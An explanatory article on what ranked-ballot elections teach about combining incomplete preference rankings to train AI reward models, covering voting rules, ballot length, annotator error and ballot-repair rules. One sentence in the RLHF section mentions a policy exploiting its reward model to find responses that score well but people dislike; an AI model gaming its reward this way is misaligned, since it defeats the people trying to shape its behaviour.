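# What Ranked-Ballot Elections Show About Combining Incomplete Preference Rankings to Train AI

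## How ranked ballots and preference labels are counted

On a ranked ballot, a voter puts the candidates in order of preference instead of marking only one. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect similar judgments from paid workers, who compare or rank several answers to one request. The companies then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. Both settings require combining many conflicting orderings, some of them incomplete or careless, into a single result.

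Social choice theory studies rules for combining people's preferences, and it goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that AI developers should draw on it. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compared it point by point with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of training a model on people's preferences.

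*Where is ranked choice voting used?*, a list from FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked ballots, includes 49 US jurisdictions that had adopted them by March 2026, among them Maine and Alaska for statewide elections. It also reports that Australia and Ireland have used them for over a century. Alaska's voters rejected a repeal of the system in November 2026 by 54% to 46%, according to *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026). Eighteen other states prohibit it, according to Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American politics.

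### Counting ranked ballots

Eric Pacuit's survey *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Number of voters | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice | 4th choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 5 | A | C | B | D |
| 7 | B | D | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | D | A |

Most public elections with ranked ballots in the United States use instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. The count starts with first choices. A has eight, B seven, C six and D none. Nobody has the 11 votes needed for a majority, so D, who has the fewest, is eliminated. D has no ballots to transfer, so C is now last and is eliminated next. All six of C's voters ranked B second, so their ballots move to B, who beats A by 13 to 8.

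Real ballots are often shorter than these. A voter who ranks two of four candidates gives a partial ranking, and a voter who ranks only one casts a single-choice ballot. Once the count has eliminated every candidate on a ballot, that ballot is exhausted and stops counting. Huang reports that in Alaska's November 2026 US House race, the Republican Nick Begich led the independent Bill Hill by 47.5% to 41.7% on first choices and won by 51.35% to 48.65% after transfers. Of the ballots that ranked the Democrat Eric Hafner first, 45% ended up with Hill, 6% with Begich, and 49% with neither finalist.

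Alaska also publishes a cast vote record, an anonymous file showing how each voter marked the ballot. FairVote ran its own count from that file and came very close to the official result. Researchers can also use such a file to recount the ballots under a rule that Alaska does not use.

Plurality and the Borda count elect different candidates on Pacuit's 21 ballots. Plurality, the ordinary rule for ballots with a single mark, counts only first choices. It elects A, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, so with four candidates a first place earns three points and a last place none. B wins under this rule, with seven first places, nine second places and five third places, for a total of 21 + 18 + 5 = 44 points.

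Condorcet proposed comparing the candidates two at a time. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in these head-to-head majority contests. Here C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. The Copeland rule extends this method to rank all the candidates by how many contests each one wins.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
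| Plurality (first choices) | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | A |
| IRV (votes in the last round) | 8 | 13 | out | out | B |
| Borda count (points) | 24 | 44 | 38 | 20 | B |
| Copeland rule (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | C |

Unlike the Copeland rule, the Borda rule takes margins of victory into account. All 21 voters prefer B to D, and all 21 votes count toward B's Borda score. Under the Copeland rule, that result counts as one win, the same as C's victory over B by a single vote.

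IRV and the Borda count agree on B by luck. *Voting Rules* (Singh, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives 100 ballots on which plurality, the Borda count, IRV and head-to-head counting elect four different candidates. Teachers pick such ballots to make a point, but the rules sometimes produce different winners in real elections too.

There may also be no Condorcet winner. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. Each option wins one contest and loses one, so the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie. On those ballots, IRV puts A first and the Borda count puts C first. The ranked pairs method, which here discards the narrowest of the three majorities, puts B first.

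Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a rule that follows one person's preferences can always produce a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options solely by how people rank those two. Practical rules usually give up the last requirement. Under the Borda count, for instance, moving C up or down on some ballots can change the collective order of A and B.

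### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. They then train it on example requests with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Preference-based fine-tuning comes after that. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described what became the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

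Preference labeling starts with a prompt, the text that a user sends to a language model, such as a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. The model's output is partly random, so developers can sample several different responses to the same prompt. An annotator, a person who judges responses to produce training data, then picks the better of two or ranks a longer list. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split each ranking into all its possible pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine.

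These pairs train a reward model, which gives every response a single score. It is usually a language model itself, with its final layer changed to put out a number instead of text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives from the assumption that each response has some hidden positive strength. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the logarithms of those strengths, this becomes

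P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For one pair the loss is

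loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the rejected response is two points ahead, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Suppose 100 annotators judge one pair and 73 of them prefer A. For that pair alone, the total loss is lowest when A's score is about one point above B's. Under this formula, disagreement among annotators counts as evidence that two responses are close in quality. That is sensible if the annotators share a standard and sometimes misapply it, but much less so if they hold two different standards. In that case, the fitted scores amount to a voting rule that behaves much like a Borda count, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains.

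With the reward model in hand, developers return to the language model, which specialists at this stage call the policy. It generates responses to a fresh supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward responses that score well. Halpern and colleagues write the goal as maximising

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

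KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has drifted from the starting model. It is the average, over responses the new model produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new model and its probability under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained to maximize the score without a penalty will find responses that score well but that people dislike. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes the policy harder toward high scores. Lambert and the InstructGPT paper use β for the weight of the penalty itself, so in their formulas a larger β strengthens the penalty.

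Some methods do not use a separate reward model. The best-known of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the annotators' pairs with a loss derived from the same Bradley-Terry formula.

Preference training was central when ChatGPT appeared. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes it as one of three main kinds of training that follow the initial text prediction. The others are imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Preferences still guide style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. AI models also supply some of the comparisons. In constitutional AI, for instance, a model judges pairs of responses against a list of principles that people have written. Conitzer and colleagues point out that somebody must still decide whose views go into the list.

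### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The parts of an election line up with the parts of this process fairly naturally, but each pairing has a weak spot.

| Election | Preference-based fine-tuning | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Annotator | Developers hire annotators and tell them what to look for |
| Candidate | Response | Candidates are few and fixed; a model can generate new responses without limit |
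| Ballot | Ranking or comparison of responses | A voter can rank the whole field; an annotator sees a small sample |
| Contest | Prompt | A contest has many voters; a prompt has few annotators |
| Counting rule | Loss of the reward model | The loss must also fit a formula that carries over to new cases |
| Winner | Scores, and then a trained model | An election ends with a result; the scores are only a step toward the model's behaviour |

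An election can have far more voters than a preference dataset has annotators. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) gives Mary Peltola 138,240 first choices, or 49.84%, in the US Senate race on 13 November, which implies about 277,000 votes in a contest between four named candidates. OpenAI had about 40 annotators for InstructGPT's tens of thousands of prompts. One careless ballot in Alaska has little effect on the count, but a careless label may be the only evidence about a particular pair of responses, and the reward model can correct it only by generalizing from other pairs.

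What counts as a candidate in preference labeling is not obvious. Conitzer and colleagues consider whether the candidates are the few responses an annotator sees, all possible responses to the prompt, or probability distributions over responses, since a model may vary its answers to a controversial question. Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt together with its response as the candidate, because developers want one scoring function that works across all prompts. On their view, training is more like one endless election, in which each voter has seen a few candidates, than like thousands of small ones.

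An election only has to choose among the current candidates. A reward model must also score responses that no annotator has read, which Dai and Fleisig compare to a vote count that measures the merit of any future candidate as well as the present ones. Halpern and colleagues divide this task into generalizing to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. Guarantees from voting theory cover only the candidates on the ballot.

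Dai and Fleisig therefore restate several of the classic guarantees. They describe each text by a list of numerical features and each person by the weight that person gives each feature. A reward model then satisfies unanimity if, whenever every person in the population would score one text above another by more than some margin, the reward model does so too, including for texts and people absent from the training data. Their version of the Condorcet condition is less faithful to the original because it replaces the majority with the population's average difference in score, which a minority with strong preferences can tip. If two people mildly prefer B and one strongly prefers A, A would win under this version, although B would win a head-to-head vote.

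Annotators also differ from voters in that they are asked to apply someone else's criteria. OpenAI recruited InstructGPT's annotators through Upwork and Scale AI, selected them with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It asked them to infer what the user wanted and, when labelling training data, to put helpfulness to the user first. Lambert and Calandra note in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) that annotators generally receive detailed instructions on which styles or values to favour. A label is therefore partly a judgement about what meets those criteria, and it can be wrong by them in a way that a sincere vote cannot. Despite their instructions, InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, and that figure alone does not show how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much from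 real differences of opinion.

The law determines who can vote in an election, but developers choose their annotators, and no one has a right to be one. Conitzer and colleagues would start with the people a system affects and, where asking all of them is impractical, draw a representative sample using the methods of citizens' assemblies.

AI developers have much more freedom than election officials to choose the form of the question. Conitzer and colleagues want a form that people find natural, that reveals what they prefer, and that developers can train on. Written comments are natural and reveal preferences well, but they are hard to train on, at least with the methods of 2024. Asking people to put responses in alphabetical order would produce answers that are easy to give and process but reveal nothing about their preferences. Rankings meet all three criteria reasonably well, though longer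 lists take more effort to rank.

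## How many options to ask people to rank

A developer who asks annotators for rankings must decide how many responses each annotator should rank and whether they may stop partway. Election authorities differ on both. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022), in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, note that ballots have room for three choices in Oakland, four in Alaska and five in New York City, while voters in Maine can rank every candidate, even in a field of 15. Scottish voters may rank as many or as few candidates as they like. Voters for Australia's House of Representatives must number every box.

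### Where voters stop

Scottish council elections show how many candidates people rank when they are free to choose the number. Most wards elect three or four councillors from six to nine candidates. Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune (2024), in *New Fairness Criteria for Truncated Ballots in Multi-Winner Ranked-Choice Elections*, report that about 14.0% of the ballots ranked a single candidate and 58.0% ranked fewer candidates than there were seats. Only 13.2% gave a complete ranking, even counting those that left off just one name. Most voters ranked no more candidates than there were seats, a small group ranked everybody, and few stopped in between. Voters may take the number of seats as a hint about how many candidates to rank, although parties that put up only two or three candidates could produce the same pattern.

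Single-choice ballots were more common in Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, which had three candidates. About 30% of voters ranked only one candidate, based on the ballot counts in McCune and Naber (2026), *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*. The share was 21% among those whose first choice was Nick Begich, 31% for Mary Peltola and 36% for Sarah Palin. Annotators might differ in the same way. If those who like one style of answer tend to stop early, the training data will contain fewer of their judgments about the remaining answers.

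Short ballots lead to exhausted ballots, but the share of ballots exhausted can overstate how much influence voters lose. Scotland fills its council seats by the single transferable vote, a relative of IRV in which a candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota (just over a quarter of the votes in a three-seat ward). Any votes above the quota move to the voters' next choices at a reduced weight. Across 1,070 Scottish elections, McCune and Naber found that 27.9% of ballots were exhausted by the final round, but the weight left on those ballots was only 7.1% of the total voting weight. Most had already helped to elect someone. Only 2.4% of all ballots were exhausted with none of the voter's top k choices winning, where k is the number of seats.

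New York's Democratic primary for mayor in June 2025 had much less exhaustion. Voters could rank up to five of eleven candidates, and Zohran Mamdani beat Andrew Cuomo in the last round by about 56% to 44%. Only about 5% of ballots were exhausted by then, according to the city Board of Elections' count. But about 80% of voters ranked Mamdani or Cuomo first, and a ballot that ranks a finalist first cannot be exhausted, however short it is. Among the other 20% of voters, about a quarter of ballots were exhausted.

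McCune and Naber list three possible reasons why voters stop ranking: ranking many candidates is hard, the voter may be indifferent among the rest, or the voter may fear helping a candidate they dislike. They conclude that the ballots don't show which reason applies. A developer, however, can ask for the reason on the labeling form. An annotator who stops after two responses could mark the others as equally good, equally bad or too difficult to judge, and the developer would need to treat the missing rankings differently in each case.

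### What a limit on length changes

*An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (Dickerson, Martin and McCune, 2023) gives an example with 500 voters and four candidates in which the winner depends on how many candidates voters can rank. If they can rank only one, B wins with 139 votes to A's 134, D's 120 and C's 107. If they can rank two, C is eliminated first, and the transfers leave D with 173 votes, A with 172 and B with 155. B is eliminated next. All of B's original supporters ranked C second, so their ballots are exhausted and D beats A by one vote. If voters can rank three, 137 of those ballots pass to A, who wins by 309 to 191. A is also the Condorcet winner.

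Tomlinson and colleagues proved that with *k* candidates, up to *k* − 1 of them can win at different ballot lengths while every voter's preferences stay the same. Four candidates and 24 voters are enough to produce three different winners. They also cut the rankings from 168 real elections to every shorter length and recounted them. The winner changed with ballot length in 42 elections (25%), with two different winners in 41 of them and three in the other.

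Dickerson and colleagues ran the same kind of recount on 1,171 elections and concluded that a limit of three or more rarely matters:

| Most candidates a voter may rank | Elections tested | Same winner as with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 418 | 100% |

The two studies report different results mostly because they count different things. Tomlinson and colleagues count an election if the winner changes at any ballot length, including a length of one, which is plurality voting. By that measure, 26% of the elections in Dickerson and colleagues' study count (293 with two different winners and 14 with three), almost the same as the earlier 25%. Most of the changes happen when voters go from ranking one candidate to ranking two or three.

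The samples also differ. More than half of the 168 elections came from unnamed organizations, and one had only nine ballots. Dickerson and colleagues object that some of the 168 had a majority winner on first choices, so no limit could change the result, and that others already had a limit, which hides voters' lower choices. They left both kinds out of their own sample, but a weakness of that sample is that 1,039 of its elections filled several seats and were recounted as if there were only one. They expect this to make the races closer and the effect of a limit larger. In the 132 elections that had a single winner, a limit of two or more changed the result only three times. In one of these, a 2021 by-election on the Isle of Bute, Liz McCabe won without a limit, but Kim Findlay would have won with a limit of three.

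Both studies assume that people would list the same favorites in the same order under any limit. A voter with only three spaces may use one for a candidate with a real chance of winning, and neither study can measure that.

The reassuring figures from elections apply only partly to AI training. Real elections usually have a few front-runners, and voters' first two or three choices tend to include one. Several responses sampled from the same model may have no front-runner at all. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated something closer to that case, with 1,000 voters who ranked candidates at random. With 12 candidates and a limit of three, the candidate who would have won with full ballots won less than half the time. Even when a limit of three doesn't change the winner, it can remove every judgment about the order of the fourth, fifth and sixth options, which a reward model also has to score.

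### Requiring a full ranking

Requiring voters to rank a minimum number of candidates does reduce the gaps in their ballots. Local elections in New South Wales, Australia, set a mild minimum. Voters must rank at least half as many candidates as there are seats, rounded up, so a voter in a four-seat contest has to rank only two. McCune and Naber examined 477 of these elections and found that 20.9% of ballots were exhausted, compared with 27.9% in Scotland. They tentatively attribute part of the difference to the minimum. The loss of voting weight, however, was nearly the same, at 6.6% in New South Wales and 7.1% in Scotland.

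Elections to Australia's House of Representatives require a complete ranking, so voters with no opinion about the lower places still have to fill them in. The easiest way is to number the candidates straight down the page, which Australians call a donkey vote. Officials draw the order of the names by lot, so researchers can compare candidates listed first with those who were not. King and Leigh, in *Are Ballot Order Effects Heterogeneous?* (2009), found that being listed first increased a candidate's share of the vote by about one percentage point. That figure is for first choices. Voters presumably care most about those, so arbitrary numbering is probably more common in the lower rankings.

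Surveys can have a much larger problem, which is that many people answer at random. Atsusaka and Kim (2025), in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, asked Americans to rank four parts of their identity (party, religion, gender and race) by importance. They also included an "anchor" question, a ranking task with a known correct answer. Someone who ranks four items at random gets the anchor right only one time in 24, so they used the failure rate to estimate that about 30% of people were answering at random.

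Many survey designers shuffle the order of the items for each respondent and assume that this takes care of the problem. Atsusaka and Kim show that it does not. Shuffling stops random answers from favoring the item at the top of the list, but the random answers remain in the data and pull every result toward an even split. Suppose 60% of attentive people put party first, and 30% of all respondents answer at random. The survey will then show

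0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% = 49.5%

A researcher who can estimate the share of responses that are random can reverse this calculation and recover the 60%. Without that estimate, the data look like genuine disagreement, and a reward model trained on them would give the options nearly equal scores.

Requiring people to rank every option is therefore a poor choice unless the collector can estimate how many answers are arbitrary. Collectors can see a blank, but once people have to fill it in, an arbitrary order looks the same as a considered one. Developers who require full rankings can adopt both precautions by shuffling the responses for each annotator and including some sets whose correct order is beyond dispute.

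### What AI datasets ask for

OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine responses for InstructGPT, but a 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a choice between two responses as the typical format. In Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset (2025), for example, annotators saw two responses and marked their preference on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. This showed roughly how strong each preference was but did not rank more than two responses. For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, also from 2025, annotators saw four responses and chose the best one. That choice settles three of the six possible pairs and leaves the order of the other three responses open.

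The move to pairs is practical because two responses fit side by side on a screen and an annotator does not have to keep eight others in mind. Pairs also suit a loss function that takes two scores at a time. Theoretical work since 2025 has made clearer what pairs leave out.

### What one comparison per person leaves out

Annotators might split evenly between two responses because nobody minds which one they get, or because half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. One comparison per annotator gives the same 50/50 result in both cases. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid dividing people could multiply the values instead of adding them. For one person from each half, this gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first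 response and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second. To apply that rule, the developer has to know which situation produced the even split.

Asking each person a second question helps distinguish indifference from firm views. A person's two answers to the same comparison will agree half the time if everyone is indifferent and picks at random, and always if everyone has a firm view. Halpern and colleagues report a stronger result from two recent papers, which assume that each person's taste is a set of weights on known features of a response, such as length or formality. Under that assumption and some mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of tastes in the population.

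That result depends heavily on the assumption about features. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) drops the assumption and considers people who only repeat the same comparison. It proves that, for any fixed number of repeats, two populations can give identical answers but have opposite true rankings of the two options.

This can happen, for example, when everyone compares A and B twice. Suppose 40% of people favor A by four points on the Bradley-Terry scale, so they choose A 98% of the time. The other 60% favor B by about 1.5 points and choose A 18% of the time. A wins half of all comparisons but leads by about 0.7 points on average. Swapping A and B gives a second population, in which B leads by about 0.7 points. Both populations give the same results: about 40.5% of people choose A both times, 40.5% choose B both times and 19% switch.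 A third comparison would distinguish the populations, since 38% of the first would choose A all three times, compared with 33% of the second. But for three comparisons, or any larger fixed number, other pairs of populations would give the same results.

Offering a third option also reveals which preferences go together. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, illustrate this with an old puzzle about buses. Half the population prefers red buses to blue ones, and half prefers company A's red bus to company B's. Every pair of buses therefore splits 50/50, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three buses the same score and predicts that each will attract a third of the passengers when all three are on offer. Asking people to pick the best of three exposes the mistake, because half choose the blue bus and the rest are split between the two red ones.

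Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a general version for a model in which each option's appeal varies from person to person along a bell curve, and the appeal of one option may be correlated with that of another. Infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any given set of pairwise results. Best-of-three choices pick out a single pattern, apart from shifts and rescalings that never affect a choice. The reason is that they reveal how common each complete order is. For three options,

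share ranking A over B over C = share preferring B to C − share choosing B as the best of three

Among three options A, B and C, people who prefer B to C either rank B first or rank A above B. Removing those who rank B first leaves those who rank A first, B second and C third. A developer with *n* options also does not have to test every possible set of three, since the number of sets required grows roughly with *n*² instead of *n*³.

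These results describe what enough data could reveal in principle. To benefit, a developer has to record which answers came from the same person and train a model that uses that information. The standard Bradley-Terry loss treats each pair separately, so collecting triples and then splitting them into pairs would lose most of the gain. Response times may be an easier kind of extra information to collect. Halpern and colleagues cite work suggesting that the time a person takes to choose is partly informative about how strong the preference is.

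### How accuracy grows with the length of the list

Teachers of large online courses face a similar problem when students grade each other. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2015), in *Aggregating Partial Rankings with Applications to Peer Grading*, simulated about 1,000 students who each ranked *k* papers by others, with every paper going to *k* graders. They combined the rankings with a form of the Borda count and checked what percentage of all pairs of papers ended up in the right order. In the first version, the graders made no mistakes:

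| Papers each student ranks | Papers mixed at random | Separate groups, each with its own papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.3% | 66.8% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 84.3% |
| 12 | 96.3% | 87.3% |

With random mixing, doubling the length of the list roughly halves the errors, but the gain per added paper shrinks quickly. Going from two papers to three adds almost ten points, while going from eight to twelve adds about two points.

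The last column shows that how the papers are mixed matters as much as how many each student grades. In that column, *k* students all grade the same *k* papers, and nobody compares those papers with any others. Grading eight papers per student this way works barely better than grading three mixed at random, because a mediocre paper in a weak group earns as many points as a good paper in a strong one. Annotation is similar, since annotators normally compare responses only within one prompt. The problem should be smaller there, because fine-tuning mostly depends on the order of responses to the same prompt. It would matter more to anyone who wanted to compare scores across prompts.

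Caragiannis and colleagues also tested unreliable graders. When students ranged from perfect judges to ones no better than a coin toss, the Borda method correctly ordered 81.6% of pairs with five papers per student and 88.3% with eight, compared with 90.4% and 94.2% under perfect grading.

Two features of the simulation favor long lists. Each paper goes to *k* graders, so a larger *k* also means more reading in total, and the simulated students never get tired. The program decides each pair separately, with a fixed chance of getting it right, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. Discarding cycles makes longer rankings more accurate. A student who gets 70% of individual pairs right will get about 74% of the pairs right in a consistent ranking of three. Real annotators might well become more careful when they see more responses, but they might also lose patience, and the simulation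 does not test which happens.

### Choosing a length

Longer lists produce more comparisons from the same amount of reading. An annotator who reads 24 responses can make 12 judgments if they come in pairs, 36 if they come in fours and 84 if they come in eights. But the judgments within a list are not independent. Someone who misreads one response in a list of eight can get seven pairs wrong, while misreading a response in a separate pair affects only that pair. Pairs are therefore a reasonable choice when the annotators share a clear standard, the responses are quick to read and the developer only wants average scores. They are better still if the same people answer more than once.

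Three is the shortest list that can show which preferences go together, provided the developer keeps each person's ranking intact. In most real elections, ballots limited to three rankings also elect the same candidate as full ballots, but that finding concerns front-runners and has no bearing on the statistical result.

Asking people to rank four to six responses seems sensible when reading takes most of the effort, since the peer-grading gains are still substantial at those numbers. With four responses, an annotator can name only the best and the worst, which settles five of the six pairs. This leaves open the order of the middle two, which is probably the hardest to judge and the least useful.

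There is little evidence for asking people to fully rank more than about six options. The extra accuracy is small even with graders who never tire, and both Scottish ballots and the survey results suggest that many people will either stop early or make up the rest. If a developer needs a longer ranking, for instance to learn how bad the worst responses are, it is safer to let annotators stop early and record why they did.

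## Finding and repairing mistaken rankings

A ranking that stops early is incomplete, but the part the person filled in is usually clear. Other rankings contain conflicting marks or a gap in the middle. Election officials have rules for reading such ballots, and cast vote records show how often they occur. Annotators' mistakes are harder to find, because a wrong label usually looks like a right one.

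### Overvotes, overranks and skips

A ranked ballot is typically a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. Voters can mismark it in three ways:

- An overvote gives two or more candidates the same rank.
- An overrank gives one candidate more than one rank.
- A skip leaves a rank blank and then uses a lower one. Blanks at the end of a ranking do not count as skips.

Pettigrew and Radley (2025), in *Overvotes, Overranks, and Skips*, searched about 3 million cast vote records for these errors. The records came from more than 150 ranked races in New York City, San Francisco, Alaska and Maine, according to their article for NBC News. In a typical race, 4.8% of voters made at least one error, and about a tenth of the mismarked ballots ended in rejection. Parry and Kidd, in *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates*, reproduce the study's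 figures for each type:

| Error | Share of all ballots | Rejection rate among those ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Overrank | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Skip | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Overvote | 0.6% | 65.8% |

A ballot with an overvote at the second rank counts for its first choice until that candidate is eliminated, and is then rejected. By the final round, errors had removed 0.53% of ballots in ranked races, compared with 0.04% in other races, which Pettigrew and Radley describe as about a tenfold difference. Ballots with an overvote account for roughly three-quarters of the rejections (0.6% × 65.8% = 0.39% of all ballots).

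Parry and Kidd of Utah Valley University argue that a skip or an overrank should not count as an error, since the software can still process the ballot. IRV itself creates gaps in rankings whenever it eliminates a candidate, and it moves on to the next name. They also consider the tenfold comparison sensational, because the difference is about one ballot in 200. Most of the places studied were using ranked ballots for the first or second time, so error rates might fall with practice.

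They are right that most mismarked ballots still count, but a ballot that software can process may still misstate what the voter meant. In one of their examples, a voter ranks B first, D second and A fifth, leaving the third and fourth ranks blank. The voter may mean that A is their third choice, far behind D, or that A is the worst of the five. The count treats A as the third choice either way. That may be acceptable in an election, but a developer who wants to know where A belongs would have reason to doubt this ranking.

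A long list of candidates may also cause errors in a ranked race. *Voter Error in Top Two Primary Can Be Far Higher*, written by Richie and Hanson-Metayer for the campaign group FairVote, compared crowded single-choice primaries in the San Francisco Bay Area with ranked races that had similar numbers of candidates. In the most extreme case, the primaries had 19 times as many overvotes.

Maloy and Ward (2021), in *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error*, separated the two causes with an experiment. They showed a mock presidential ballot to more than 6,000 online respondents in four states and randomly assigned each person to check one candidate, rank the candidates or grade them. They also randomly varied whether the ballot listed six or eight candidates. The odds of a mismarked ballot were about 2.4 times as high with ranking as with checking one name. Ranking made no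 detectable difference to the share of void ballots, which contained no countable vote.

With eight candidates, ranked ballots had a mismarking rate about 11 percentage points higher than single-choice ballots. The form may have caused some of this difference, because it offered only six ranks and people probably gave the sixth to several candidates they disliked. A labeling form can avoid this problem by offering as many ranks as there are responses.

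Results from real elections are less reassuring about void ballots. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *1 in 20 voters make ballot mistakes with ranked choice voting* reports that errors removed 0.35% of ranked ballots in the first round alone, compared with 0.04% in other races. The experiment better isolates the effect of ballot design, but its respondents had nothing at stake and may have been careless with every kind of ballot.

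### Who makes the errors

In New York City, the rate of overvotes that invalidate a ballot fell from 1.2% in 2021 to 0.9% in 2025, according to the NYC Campaign Finance Board's *Voter Analysis Report*. Practice may explain the fall, but the share of voters who ranked more than one candidate in at least one race also dropped, from 88.3% to 79.0%, and a voter who fills in only one bubble cannot overvote.

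*More Choices, More Problems?* (Cormack, 2023) found that districts with lower incomes and less education had more voided ballots in the city's 2021 primary. Parry and Kidd object that the two elections Cormack used for comparison were easy wins for popular incumbents, which makes it hard to blame ranking for the difference. Cormack's follow-up on the 2025 primary, *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026), found far fewer voided ballots overall. Districts with less education still had more of them, but the link had weakened.

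Pettigrew and Radley found similar gaps between precincts in the 2021 Democratic primary for mayor. Mismarking was 3 percentage points more common where nearly all voters were Black than where almost none were, and 4.4 points more common in mostly Hispanic precincts than in those with very few Hispanic voters. It was 3.3 points less common where nearly everyone had a bachelor's degree than where almost nobody did. These differences are large compared with the citywide rate of 3.9%.

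Precinct data cannot show which individuals made the mistakes. Maloy and Ward had data on individuals, and education had no clear effect in their comparison of ranked and single-choice ballots. Black and Asian respondents were more likely to mismark a ballot, and older respondents were less likely to. Something other than education may therefore explain part of the pattern in New York's less educated districts.

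The Herbert Institute's *Addressing Increased Error Rates*, another paper from Utah Valley University, suggests that counting the discarded ballots probably wouldn't change election results much. This is more plausible if the discarded ballots resemble the rest, but unequal error rates make that resemblance less certain. Developers run the same risk when they delete flawed labels, since they may remove a larger share of labels from some groups of annotators than from others.

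### Rules for repairing a ballot

McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, describes how American election offices read mismarked ballots:

| Error | Usual rule | Known exception |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Ignore the blank and move lower choices up | Alaska ignores everything after two blanks in a row |
| Overrank | Use the candidate's highest rank and ignore the repeats | None |
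| Overvote | Ignore that rank and all lower ones | Minneapolis ignores that rank but continues below it |

Colorado follows the usual rule on overvotes, according to Boulder County's guide for ballot reviewers, *Determination of Voter Intent* (2023). If a voter ranks A first, both B and C second, and D third, only the vote for A can count in Colorado, whereas in Minneapolis the ballot would pass from A to D.

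A developer can recover more from the same marks than IRV can. IRV assigns each ballot to one candidate at a time, so it cannot use a shared second place. A reward model trains on pairs, and five of the six pairs on this ballot are clear: A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C is unknown. This assumes the voter meant to mark a tie and did not fill in the wrong bubble.

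The choice of rule can decide a close race. In a 2021 city council election in Portland, Maine, Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez tied in the final round with 8,529 votes each, and Rodriguez won after a hand recount. When McCune reran the ballot file under the Minneapolis rule, Mazer won 8,552 to 8,539. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork*, a law review article, notes that differences between local rules affect how many ballots officials disqualify and recommends a standard set of rules.

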